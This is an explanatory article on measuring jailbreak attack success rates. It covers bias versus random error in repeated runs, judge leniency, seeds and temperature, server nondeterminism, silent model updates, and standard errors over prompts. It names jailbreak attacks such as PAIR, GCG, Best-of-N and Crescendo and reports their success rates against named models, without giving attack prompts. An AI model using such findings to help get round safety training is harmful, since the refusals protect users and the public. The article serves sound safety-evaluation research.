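# Random Variation and Systematic Error in Repeated Measurements of Jailbreak Success

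## What an attack success rate measures and how it can be wrong

A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, such as helping to set up a phishing website. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, and researchers test that training by attacking the models. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test for which a judge decided that the attack succeeded. Companies and academics use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack beats older ones.

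Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same test can give a slightly different rate each time. Evaluators often repeat the test, commonly five times, and report the mean and the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures only how much the rate varies between repetitions. A result such as 53.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points can therefore look exact and still contain a large error, because an error shared by all five repetitions does not add to the standard deviation.

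### From a request to a rate

The pipeline is everything that produces the reported rate, and a run is one pass through it that ends in an ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the pipeline's parts.

The test starts from a base prompt, here the phishing request in plain words. The attack either rewrites that prompt or keeps the wording and changes the settings of the target model (the model under attack). The target model's response depends on the prompt it receives and on its settings, which are the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words), and the length limit. A judge compares the response with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another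 language model. A counting rule then turns the verdicts on the phishing request into one entry in the final tally.

The counting rule matters because many evaluations allow more than one response per request. The number they allow is the attempt budget, K. For a test with n requests, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form of the ASR, which in simplified notation is

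ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

where Sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts at least one of the responses to request i, up to K of them, and 0 if it accepts none. When K is 1, the ASR is just the average verdict. When K is 100, an attack that fails 99 times on the phishing request and then gets one acceptance scores the same on that request as an attack that works at once. The name is therefore a little misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate is a share of attack goals, not of attacks.

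A change in any part of the pipeline can change the ASR, sometimes by a lot. Nguyen and colleagues tested a family of attacks that use languages with little training data, on 50 requests and three target models. A keyword rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, gave an ASR of 96.0%. A language model that followed written scoring instructions gave 2.7%. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the target models, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a response doesn't refuse the request, but it doesn't help with it either. Whether it should count as a success depends on what the test is meant to find out, and can't be determined from the ASR formula.

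### The true rate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASRs to the results of a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages are facts about the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about patients in general, and the percentages are only estimates of the survival rates in that wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. An ASR is also an estimate, so a reader needs to know its estimand to judge how good it is.

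Their answer has three parts: a criterion for which responses count as harmful, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They call the criterion, s, an "oracle" because it returns the correct verdict on every response. Where a company's usage policy defines harm, the oracle would be an expert who applied the policy without mistakes. The judge, J, is an often poor stand-in for s. Researchers observe J's verdicts but want to draw conclusions about s.

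The true rate is then the long-run average ASR that a correct application of the stated criterion would give. It is an average because the target model's responses vary, so the number of truly harmful ones differs slightly between runs.

An attack has a true success rate only relative to a criterion for success, and a precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition perfectly, and the resulting rate would be correct but have nothing to do with safety. In practice, vague criteria are a more common problem. According to the same paper, jailbreak studies seldom describe their success criteria in detail, and a judge's accuracy has no meaning without a criterion.

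### Random error and systematic error

Once there is a true rate, an ASR can differ from it through systematic error, random error, or both. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably. It is measured relative to the average of an infinite number of repetitions, and its own average is generally taken to be zero. The two parts add up to the whole error.

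The international standard, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), uses a second pair of terms to describe the measuring method itself. Trueness is the closeness of the long-run average to the true value. Precision is the closeness of the results to one another under stated conditions, usually measured by a standard deviation. A note adds that precision "does not relate to the true value". Bias is the long-run average minus the true value. It is the total of all the systematic errors, which can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

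"Accuracy" once meant only what ISO now calls trueness, until it became clear that many people took it to include random error. "Bias" is a much older term, but ISO records that some professions, such as doctors and lawyers, had philosophical objections to it, and the standard's committee preferred a more positive word. Accuracy now covers both trueness and precision, and according to JCGM's entry on measurement accuracy, the word should not be used for either alone. It is easy to make this mistake by calling a jailbreak success rate accurate when its small standard deviation shows only that it is precise.

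ISO wrote its standard for methods that yield a value on a continuous scale, and a judge's verdict is a bare yes or no. The standard does allow the value to be the outcome of a calculation from many observations, though, and an ASR over a few hundred requests is close enough to that for the definitions to carry over. Each run then has the form

ASR of a run = true rate + bias + random error of that run

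and the mean of five runs has the form

mean ASR = true rate + bias + average of the five random errors.

The true rate and the bias are the same in every run, so averaging doesn't change them. Averaging shrinks only the last term, because positive and negative random errors tend to cancel, and more runs shrink it further.

The standard deviation starts from the distance between each run and the mean. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

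ASR of a run − mean ASR = random error of that run − average of the five random errors.

Subtracting one run's measured success rate from another's cancels the true rate and the bias that the runs share, so neither can be calculated from the differences between runs alone.

### A worked example

The worked example from here on is an invented evaluation with 200 harmful prompts and five runs, in which the judge counts 105, 107, 106, 108 and 104 successes. The true rate is 40%, so on average 80 of the 200 prompts lead to a harmful response. The measured rate is higher because the judge marks harmless responses as harmful more often than it misses harmful ones. We also assume that the average over infinitely many runs of this pipeline would be 53%, which makes the bias exactly 13 percentage points.

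| Run | Judged successes | ASR | Random error (points) | ASR without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 52.5% | −0.5 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 107 | 53.5% | +0.5 | 40.5% |
| 3 | 106 | 53.0% | 0.0 | 40.0% |
| 4 | 108 | 54.0% | +1.0 | 41.0% |
| 5 | 104 | 52.0% | −1.0 | 39.0% |
| Mean | 106 | 53.0% | 0.0 | 40.0% |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0.79 points | 0.79 | 0.79 points |

The squares of the five distances from the mean are 0.25, 0.25, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.5. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 0.625. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.79 percentage points.

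The last column shows what an unbiased pipeline would have reported with the same random errors. Its results are correct on average and the actual pipeline's are off by 13 points, but both have a standard deviation of 0.79. A reader who saw only that figure could not tell which pipeline it came from. The bias is about 16 times the standard deviation, so anyone who used the standard deviation as the likely distance from the truth would greatly underestimate the error.

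Averaging more runs would not help much either. The expected squared error of a single run is the squared bias, here 169, plus the variance, which is 0.625 if the true standard deviation is 0.79. Averaging five independent runs cuts the variance to 0.125 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total falls only from 169.625 to 169.125. Averaging five hundred runs would give a very precise estimate of 53%, with the same bias.

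The people who run an evaluation do not know that the true rate is 40%. All real measurement has this problem, and ISO notes that in practice an accepted reference value takes the place of the true one, for example a value that a scientific group has agreed on after joint experiments. In a jailbreak evaluation, careful human labels can provide the reference value. They have to come from outside the five runs, because comparing the runs with each other cannot reveal an error they all share.

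### Reliability and validity

The social sciences make a similar distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability concerns how much results vary from one sample or repetition to another. Validity is how well a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. It is broader than trueness because it also covers the choice of criterion. For example, the hibiscus test has perfect trueness but no validity as a test of safety.

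Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to attack success rates and say that their main concern is validity. Confidence intervals and significance tests account for sampling variation, but they cannot fix a comparison between rates that measure different things, or that measure the same thing with different errors. In the medical example, a large enough trial could find a statistically significant difference between two-year survival on one treatment and three-year survival on another, but this would not show that the first treatment was better.

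A measurement can easily be reliable without being valid. The paper gives the example of counting the sevens in a bicycle's serial number. Every count gives the same answer, with a standard deviation of zero, but the answer tells you nothing useful about the bicycle. In a less obvious case, researchers run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on two successive versions of a system. If the developers have added the questions to the training data in the meantime, the second score no longer measures what the first did, even though the researchers followed the same procedure. Shared test suites for jailbreaks, which fix the requests and the length of the responses, can have the same problem. Two target models tested in the same way can still have different errors, because the judge misreads one model's style of answering more often than the other's.

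The paper is a position paper that argues from algebra, examples in well-known studies and its own experiments. It does not survey the size of the bias across published evaluations, so it leaves open how often bias is a larger problem than chance. In small tests, chance can matter a good deal. With 50 requests, a single changed verdict moves the rate by two points, and Nguyen and colleagues, who did not repeat their complete experiment, decline to claim statistical significance for the differences they observed. But when five runs of an evaluation agree to within about a point, a sixth would add little. If the rate is badly wrong, the cause is almost certainly something the runs had in common.

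What the runs have in common depends partly on the experiment's design. ISO stresses that any figure for precision depends critically on the conditions under which measurements are repeated. The division between random and systematic error depends on those conditions too. When one judge scores all five runs, its leniency is part of the bias. If a different judge scored each run, some of the error from leniency would appear as differences between runs, which the standard deviation measures.

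## Deciding what is drawn afresh in each of the five runs

An error that all five runs share becomes part of the bias, even if the evaluator randomly chose the part of the pipeline that causes it. So the evaluator has to decide before the first run which parts to redraw for each run.

JCGM's vocabulary names the two ends of this choice. Under repeatability conditions, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place stay the same, and the measurements are made within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and measuring systems differ. In a jailbreak evaluation, the judge is part of the measuring system, and the nearest thing to a place is the hardware or company that runs the target model. Five runs in one afternoon with one judge and one server are therefore close to repeatability conditions. Five laboratories that each did one run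 with their own judge and server would be working under reproducibility conditions, and their results would normally vary more. Many designs fall in between, so JCGM advises people who report reproducibility to list what they changed and what they didn't.

Six main things could be drawn afresh in each run. One is the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random choices.

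| Part of the pipeline | What redrawing it shows | What fixing it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seed | How much the rate depends on which attack prompts the search happened to find | Good or bad luck in that search |
| Target model's sampling | How often the same prompt gets a different response | Prompts that work only some of the time |
| Judge's sampling | How often the judge contradicts itself on the same response | Verdicts that could have gone the other way |
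| Prompt sample | How much the rate depends on which harmful requests are in the test | An unusually easy or hard set of requests |
| Date | Changes to a hosted model or its filters | A result that has gone out of date |
| Hardware or provider | Differences between servers and their software | A rate peculiar to one server |

Evaluators often have good reason to use the same prompts in every run, because a fixed set makes models easier to compare. The standard deviation then describes only that set. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new and the rest from older collections. PAIR, an automated attack that uses a second language model to write the prompts, succeeded against the open model Vicuna on 58% of the new requests, but on 81% and 83% of those from the two older sources. The researchers attribute such gaps mostly to the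 different mix of topics. Five runs on any one of these groups could agree closely and still be a poor guide to the success rates on the other two.

### One judge or five

Judges can differ a good deal in leniency. In Larsen (2025), *The Instability of Safety*, two language models used the same written instructions to judge the same 35,005 responses to harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B marked 1,955 of them (5.6%) as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 2,915 (8.3%). The gap of 2.7 percentage points comes from the judges alone. An evaluator who used only one of them would have the same level of leniency in every run and see no sign of the gap.

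Suppose five judges, with biases of 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 points, each score one run in the worked example, and the random errors stay the same. The judged successes become 89, 99, 106, 116 and 120, or ASRs of 44.5%, 49.5%, 53.0%, 58.0% and 60.0%. The mean is still 53%, but the standard deviation rises from 0.79 to 6.3 points. If the most lenient judge had scored all five runs, the results would have been near 61% and agreed to within about a point. When it scores only one of the five, its result is well above the mean and so stands out.

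The five runs still don't reveal the five judges' average leniency of 13 points. Drawing a new judge for each run reveals only the errors on which judges differ, and language models trained on similar text may well misread the same responses in the same way.

### Attack seeds and temperatures

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied the seed, the target model's temperature and the judge's temperature separately. They tested four attacks: Best-of-N, which tries many variants of a prompt, and PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which use a language model to develop the attack. The five targets were open-weight models from Meta, Google and IBM with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. The researchers generated each attack with five seeds, using requests from JailbreakBench.

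They also changed the number of harmful verdicts in a row that a success requires, from the usual one up to ten. This is the reverse of an attempt budget, under which a single success among K responses is enough. Across 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge, they found these effects when they evaluated the finished attack prompts:

| Change | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Different attack seed | Up to 20 points between seeds in most combinations, 50 in the worst |
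| Target temperature from 0 to 1 | At most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Judge temperature from 0 to 1 | A fall of 15 to 54 points |
| Ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one | A fall of 12 to 24 points |

The settings also had some effect while the attacks were still searching for prompts. The target model's temperature during the search changed the final rate by at most 14 points for the smaller models and 18 for the largest. The judge's temperature changed it by at most 8 points, except for Best-of-N with the larger judge, where it changed the rate by up to 30. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one before accepting an attack prompt raised the final rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points.

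The seed result is weak evidence because it rests on only ten prompts, so a spread of 20 points between the highest and lowest seed is a difference of two prompts. The paper's appendix gives the number of prompts as 1,000 when explaining the confidence intervals, but JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests. The rates in the results section (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of two, as they would be for ten prompts and five seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds for an absolute rate, which is safer than their conclusion that papers can leave out the seed when they only rank attacks.

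The paper is also inconsistent about the judge's temperature. In the introduction, the researchers write that raising it from 0 to 1 "inflates" the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. In the results, raising it lowers the ASR, and the 54 points are the fall from 86% to 32% for Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule. Arithmetic supports the results section. Let p be the probability that the judge marks a response as harmful at temperature 1. If its verdicts are independent, ten in a row will be harmful with probability p¹⁰, which is only 35% for p = 0.9. At temperature 0, the judge always returns its more likely verdict, so it marks the same response as harmful all ten times. With a single verdict, raising the temperature could raise or lower the ASR, since the judge would sometimes mark a response with p = 0.9 as harmless and one with p = 0.1 as harmful.

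At a judge temperature of 0, the ten-verdict rule gave the same ASR as a single verdict in every combination. The judge's verdicts were perfectly consistent, but this doesn't make them correct. A keyword rule also gives the same verdict every time, and when Chao and colleagues compared one with the majority vote of three experts, it marked 64.2% of the harmless responses as harmful. Setting the judge to temperature 0 removes the random variation in its verdicts from the standard deviation but leaves its consistent mistakes in the mean. It also makes borderline responses harder to spot.

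### Does a single verdict overstate the rate?

Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points under the ten-verdict rule, and concluded that a single verdict biases the rate upward. This doesn't follow. A single verdict estimates the average of p over the responses. The ten-verdict rule estimates the average of p¹⁰, which can never be larger, whatever the correct verdicts are. Their appendix shows that the rate keeps falling as the required number of verdicts grows, until only the prompts that succeed every time remain. Each required number defines a different quantity, so the difference between two of the rates is not an error in either.

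The ten-verdict rate can easily be too low. If a judge recognises each truly harmful response 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only about 60% of those responses will get ten harmful verdicts in a row. The rule filters out harmless responses that the judge labels harmful by chance, but not those it mislabels every time. Whether a single verdict gives too high a rate depends on how often the judge rejects harmful responses and accepts harmless ones, which repeated verdicts from the same judge can't establish.

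The argument for an upward bias is stronger when the attack itself uses the judge to search. In these experiments, Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 variants of a prompt and stopped when the judge accepted a response. Suppose a judge accepts one harmless response in a thousand by chance. Over 10,000 tries, it is almost certain to accept at least one, even if the target model never produces anything harmful. A fresh verdict on the final response would remove most of these accidental successes, so it should be counted instead of the verdict that ended the search.

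### Temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Many evaluators set the target model's temperature to 0 so that it always chooses the most likely next word. Five runs should then, in principle, give identical responses. Monteuuis and colleagues tested this by sending 20 prompts ten times each to two commercial models. They used harmless prompts, such as arithmetic problems and a request for a haiku, because jailbreaks would have broken the provider's terms of service. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

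Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to how servers process requests. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times. This usually doesn't matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the response builds on that word.

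The laboratory asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can also significantly change responses, especially in models that reason at length before they answer.

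These differences can affect safety verdicts too. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across the five runs. At temperature 1 the range was 13% to 24%. The labels were refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, so not every change would alter a yes-or-no verdict.

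Part of this variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature 0 to 154 of the prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with one prompt out of 643. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Comparing labels on identical responses isolates the judge's noise, but it gives only a minimum for that noise across the whole test, because responses that differ may be harder to judge.

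Five runs at temperature 0 can have a small standard deviation that mostly reflects server load and noise in the judge's scores. If the public uses the model at temperature 1, this standard deviation leaves out most of the variation that users would see.

### When the model changes

When runs are further apart, the model itself may change between them. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues first found that GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to a request, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of those to GPT-4. By 5 June 2024, after they had published the attack prompts, its success rate on the GPT models had fallen to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so the large fall must have been in GPT-3.5. Five runs on GPT-3.5 on one day before the change could have agreed closely on a figure that was some 40 points too high a few months later.

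Hosting made a much smaller difference in the benchmark. Running some models through the company Together AI instead of on local machines changed the ASR by at most 1 to 3 points, which is still more than the standard deviation of 0.79 in the worked example.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for over four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The overall rate was about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or roughly a 3% chance of a change in any two weeks. The rate varied a lot between providers, from zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints to 2.2 a year at Fireworks.

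Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found a higher rate of change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Neither study measured refusals or jailbreaks, so the changes they detected may not have affected any ASR. But both show that five runs spread over several weeks may not all test the same model.

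*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways the system behind a model name can change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider removes the model or puts another behind the same name. Someone who checks only the name may not notice either. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat while moving it through several versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one covered by the company's published safety evaluation. Temperature 0 and a fixed seed can't solve this, because they limit random variation only while the underlying model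 stays the same.

The right dates for the runs depend on the claim. To describe a model as it was in one week, an evaluator can complete all five runs quickly, request a dated version if there is one, and report the date. A claim about the service over several months requires runs spread across those months. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) repeated an identical set-up on four dates about two weeks apart and found that the measured difference between a model's high-effort and low-effort settings varied over time. If an update takes effect between the third and fourth runs of a jailbreak test, the standard deviation mixes random variation with the difference between two models, and the mean describes neither model.

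### Runs that only look independent

Five runs may also share more than the evaluator intended, and the most obvious cause is a cache. Evaluation software may save responses to avoid the cost of repeating a query, then return the saved text in runs two to five. If only the responses are cached, the standard deviation across runs will measure only the judge's noise. If the judge's verdicts are cached as well, it will be exactly zero.

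Reusing a seed can make all five runs identical, even at a high temperature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving software in which a request with the same seed gets the same response at any temperature. This is useful for finding bugs, but five runs with one seed would be five copies of one run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of words but not the numerical differences between batches, so the copies would be less exact on an ordinary server. The standard deviation would then be small but not zero, which makes the mistake harder to recognise.

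Generating attack prompts can be slow and expensive, so an evaluator may do it once and reuse the same prompts in all five runs. JailbreakBench stores attack prompts for this purpose. This is a sound way to measure how well those particular prompts work. But if the claim is about the attack method, all five runs share the chance error from a single search for prompts.

Replaying the same attack prompts in all five runs can hide a large random error. Suppose that luck in the search for prompts moves the ASR with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that everything after the search adds a standard deviation of 0.79 points, as in the worked example. If each run searches for new prompts, the standard deviation across runs would be about 3.1 points, and the mean of the five would typically miss the pipeline's long-run average by about 1.4 points. If every run replays the same prompts, the standard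 deviation would be about 0.79 points, but the mean would typically miss by about 3 points. Replaying the prompts would therefore make the result look about four times as precise while more than doubling its random error.

The evaluator can easily find most of these problems by comparing the saved attack prompts, responses and verdicts from different runs, along with their seeds and request times. If long responses at temperature 1 match word for word, the likely explanation is a cache or a reused seed. Identical refusals are only weak evidence of a problem, because refusals are often short and formulaic. Identical attack prompts from a method that should search at random suggest that the search ran only once.

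## Calculating and reading the standard deviation of five runs

If the five runs are independent, their standard deviation and standard error both measure random error and are easy to confuse.

### From five results to an interval

The standard deviation, 0.79 points in the worked example, describes single runs. It is roughly how far one run tends to fall from the pipeline's long-run average. Doing more runs gives a better estimate of it but doesn't make it smaller. The standard error describes the mean of the five runs, which varies less. Averaging R independent runs divides the variance by R, so

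standard error = standard deviation / √R = 0.79 / √5 = 0.35 points.

The standard error leads to a confidence interval for the long-run average. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the right value in 95% of repeated experiments. With a large number of runs, the interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier has to be larger. The t distribution, which allows for this, gives 2.776 for four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs). The interval is then

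53.0 ± 2.776 × 0.354 = 53.0 ± 0.98,

or 52.0% to 54.0%. An evaluator who used 1.96 instead would report 52.3% to 53.7%, and intervals calculated that way would contain the long-run average only about 88% of the time.

A single new run varies more than a mean of five. The 95% range for a sixth run is 53.0 ± 2.776 × 0.79 × √(1 + 1/5), or 50.6% to 55.4%. A single repeat that gives 51% is therefore consistent with the original result, even though 51% lies outside the confidence interval for the mean.

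A paper that reports "53.0 ± 0.8" should therefore state what the 0.8 is. If it is a standard error from five runs, the runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, more than twice that of the worked example.

### Five runs measure the spread poorly

The standard deviation of five runs is a noisy estimate. If the random errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the observed one. These factors are √(4/11.14) and √(4/0.484), where 4 is the degrees of freedom and the divisors cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution. In the worked example, the observed standard deviation of 0.79 points gives an interval of 0.47 to 2.27 points, so an evaluator can't rule out that the true value is above two points.

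The typical error in a standard deviation from five runs is about a third of its value. Reducing the error to a tenth of the standard deviation takes about 50 runs. Calling one pipeline steadier than another after five runs each is therefore risky. Even when two pipelines have the same true standard deviation, the larger observed value will be more than three times the smaller about one time in 20.

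In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured run-to-run spread on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. They ran the requests five times at temperature 0.7 on two small open models and on versions fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary questions and answers. The gap between the lowest and highest of the five results was generally wider for the fine-tuned models. For five normally distributed results, this gap averages 2.33 standard deviations and is about as noisy as the standard deviation calculated from the same results. One wide gap would therefore be weak evidence that fine-tuning increases the spread, but the pattern recurred across models and stages of training, which is better evidence.

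### Where the spread comes from

When every run uses the same prompts, the run-to-run variance has a simple formula. Let pᵢ be the probability that request i counts as a success in a given run. The outcome is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for a prompt that always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a prompt with an even chance. If the outcomes of different prompts are independent within a run, their variances add up. The ASR is the number of successes divided by n, which divides the variance by n², so

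variance of one run's ASR = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n².

Suppose each of the 200 prompts had a 53% chance of success. The sum would be 200 × 0.53 × 0.47 = 49.8, and the standard deviation would be √49.8 / 200, or 3.5 points. The observed standard deviation is less than a quarter of that. Under this assumption, five runs would agree as closely as those in the worked example only about once in 200 experiments.

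The number of successes in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1.58, so its variance is 2.5. One pattern that fits is 101 prompts that always succeed, 89 that always fail and 10 that have an even chance of succeeding. Those ten prompts contribute 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the variance, and the average number of successes is 101 + 5 = 106. Other patterns fit too. For example, 28 prompts that each succeed one time in ten would add almost the same variance as the ten even-chance prompts. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the number of even-chance prompts could be anywhere from about 4 to 83.

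A low spread at a rate near 50% means that each prompt tends to have the same outcome every time. It doesn't mean that the prompts resemble each other, since about half of them succeed and half fail. (At rates near 0% or 100%, which large attempt budgets can produce, the spread is small in any case.)

Ten unstable prompts in 200 is realistic for a model at temperature 0, where the two steadiest models in Larsen's test gave mixed labels on about 5% of prompts. The highest share at temperature 1 was 24%, for Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt with mixed outcomes in five runs adds at most 0.3 to the estimated sum of variances, so at that share the standard deviation of a yes-or-no ASR is at most 0.9 points on Larsen's 876 prompts and could reach 1.9 points on 200. The share may be different for jailbroken requests, because an attack can make a model answer inconsistently on a prompt it would otherwise firmly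 refuse.

The unstable prompts may also be concentrated in a few topics. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and pooled Llama 3.1 8B's responses across four temperatures. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. Two test sets of the same size can therefore have quite different run-to-run spreads just because one contains more copyright requests.

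### A better estimate from the same five runs

An evaluator who has saved the result of each prompt can estimate the spread much more precisely than from the five ASRs. For a prompt with k successes in five runs, the unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is k(5 − k)/20. Suppose the saved results of the worked example look like this:

| Successes in five runs | Prompts | Estimated variance per prompt | Total |
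|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | | 2.6 |

The square root of 2.6 is 1.61 successes, or 0.81 points, close to the 0.79 from the five ASRs. The prompt-level estimate is more reliable, though. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated five runs of a 100-question test with an even chance of success on every question, and the usual estimate had about 500 times the variance of the prompt-level one. The factor is smaller when fewer prompts vary, about 46 for the worked example's ten even-chance prompts, but that still reduces the typical error in the standard deviation from about a third of its value to about 5%.

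Wang points out that the prompt-level method is valid only if chance acts separately on each prompt. If something raises or lowers the chance of success on all the prompts in a run together, the five ASRs will vary more than the prompt-level estimate predicts. Possible causes include an update to the model between runs, or an attack that searches for one piece of text per run and adds it to every request. Comparing the standard deviation of the five ASRs with the prompt-level estimate is an easy way to look for such a cause, although a moderate gap could be due to chance.

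Fine-tuning has this kind of shared effect. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. With 440 prompts and rates near these, independent chance on each prompt would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, so five results would span at most about 4.6 points on average. The nine-point range suggests that the five models differed in safety, but it is the widest of many ranges in the study and so probably exaggerates the usual difference.

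### The same prompts or new ones

The interval from 52.0% to 54.0% applies only to the 200 prompts in the test, but most readers want to know how well the attack would work on harmful requests of that kind in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes these two quantities. In the trade site ExecutiveGov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on a wider population of similar questions.

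For the wider population, the choice of prompts becomes a source of random error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a very large set of possible questions. The variance then has two parts:

variance of the mean ASR = (V_between + V_within / R) / n.

V_between is the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ across prompts. V_within is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance in outcomes when the same prompt is repeated. More runs reduce only the error from V_within, but more prompts reduce the error from both.

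In the worked example, V_within is 2.5/200 = 0.0125. The two parts together must equal the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with a 53% chance, which is 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.2491. That leaves 0.2366 for V_between, or 95% of the total. The standard errors follow:

| Runs | Same 200 prompts | New prompts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 points | 3.53 points |
| 5 | 0.35 points | 3.46 points |
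| 20 | 0.18 points | 3.44 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.44 points |

With five runs, the standard error for new prompts is about ten times the standard error for the same prompts, so the 95% interval widens from 52–54% to roughly 46–60%. The four runs after the first reduced the standard error for new prompts by only 0.07 percentage points.

A reader can work this out from a published result without seeing the individual verdicts. If the runs used the same prompts and the outcomes were yes or no, then approximately

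(standard error for new prompts)² = p(1 − p)/n − (1 − 1/R) × (run-to-run standard deviation)²,

where p is the mean ASR. In squared percentage points, the worked example gives 12.46 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 11.96, and the square root is 3.46. The first term is usually much larger than the second, so the number of prompts says more about the precision of the result than the reported standard deviation does.

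The standard deviation can be zero even when the success rate on new prompts is uncertain. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, consider a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt, and an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. Every run would give exactly 50%, but the 95% interval for the success rate on new prompts is 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and Beyer and colleagues cite studies that used as few as 40.

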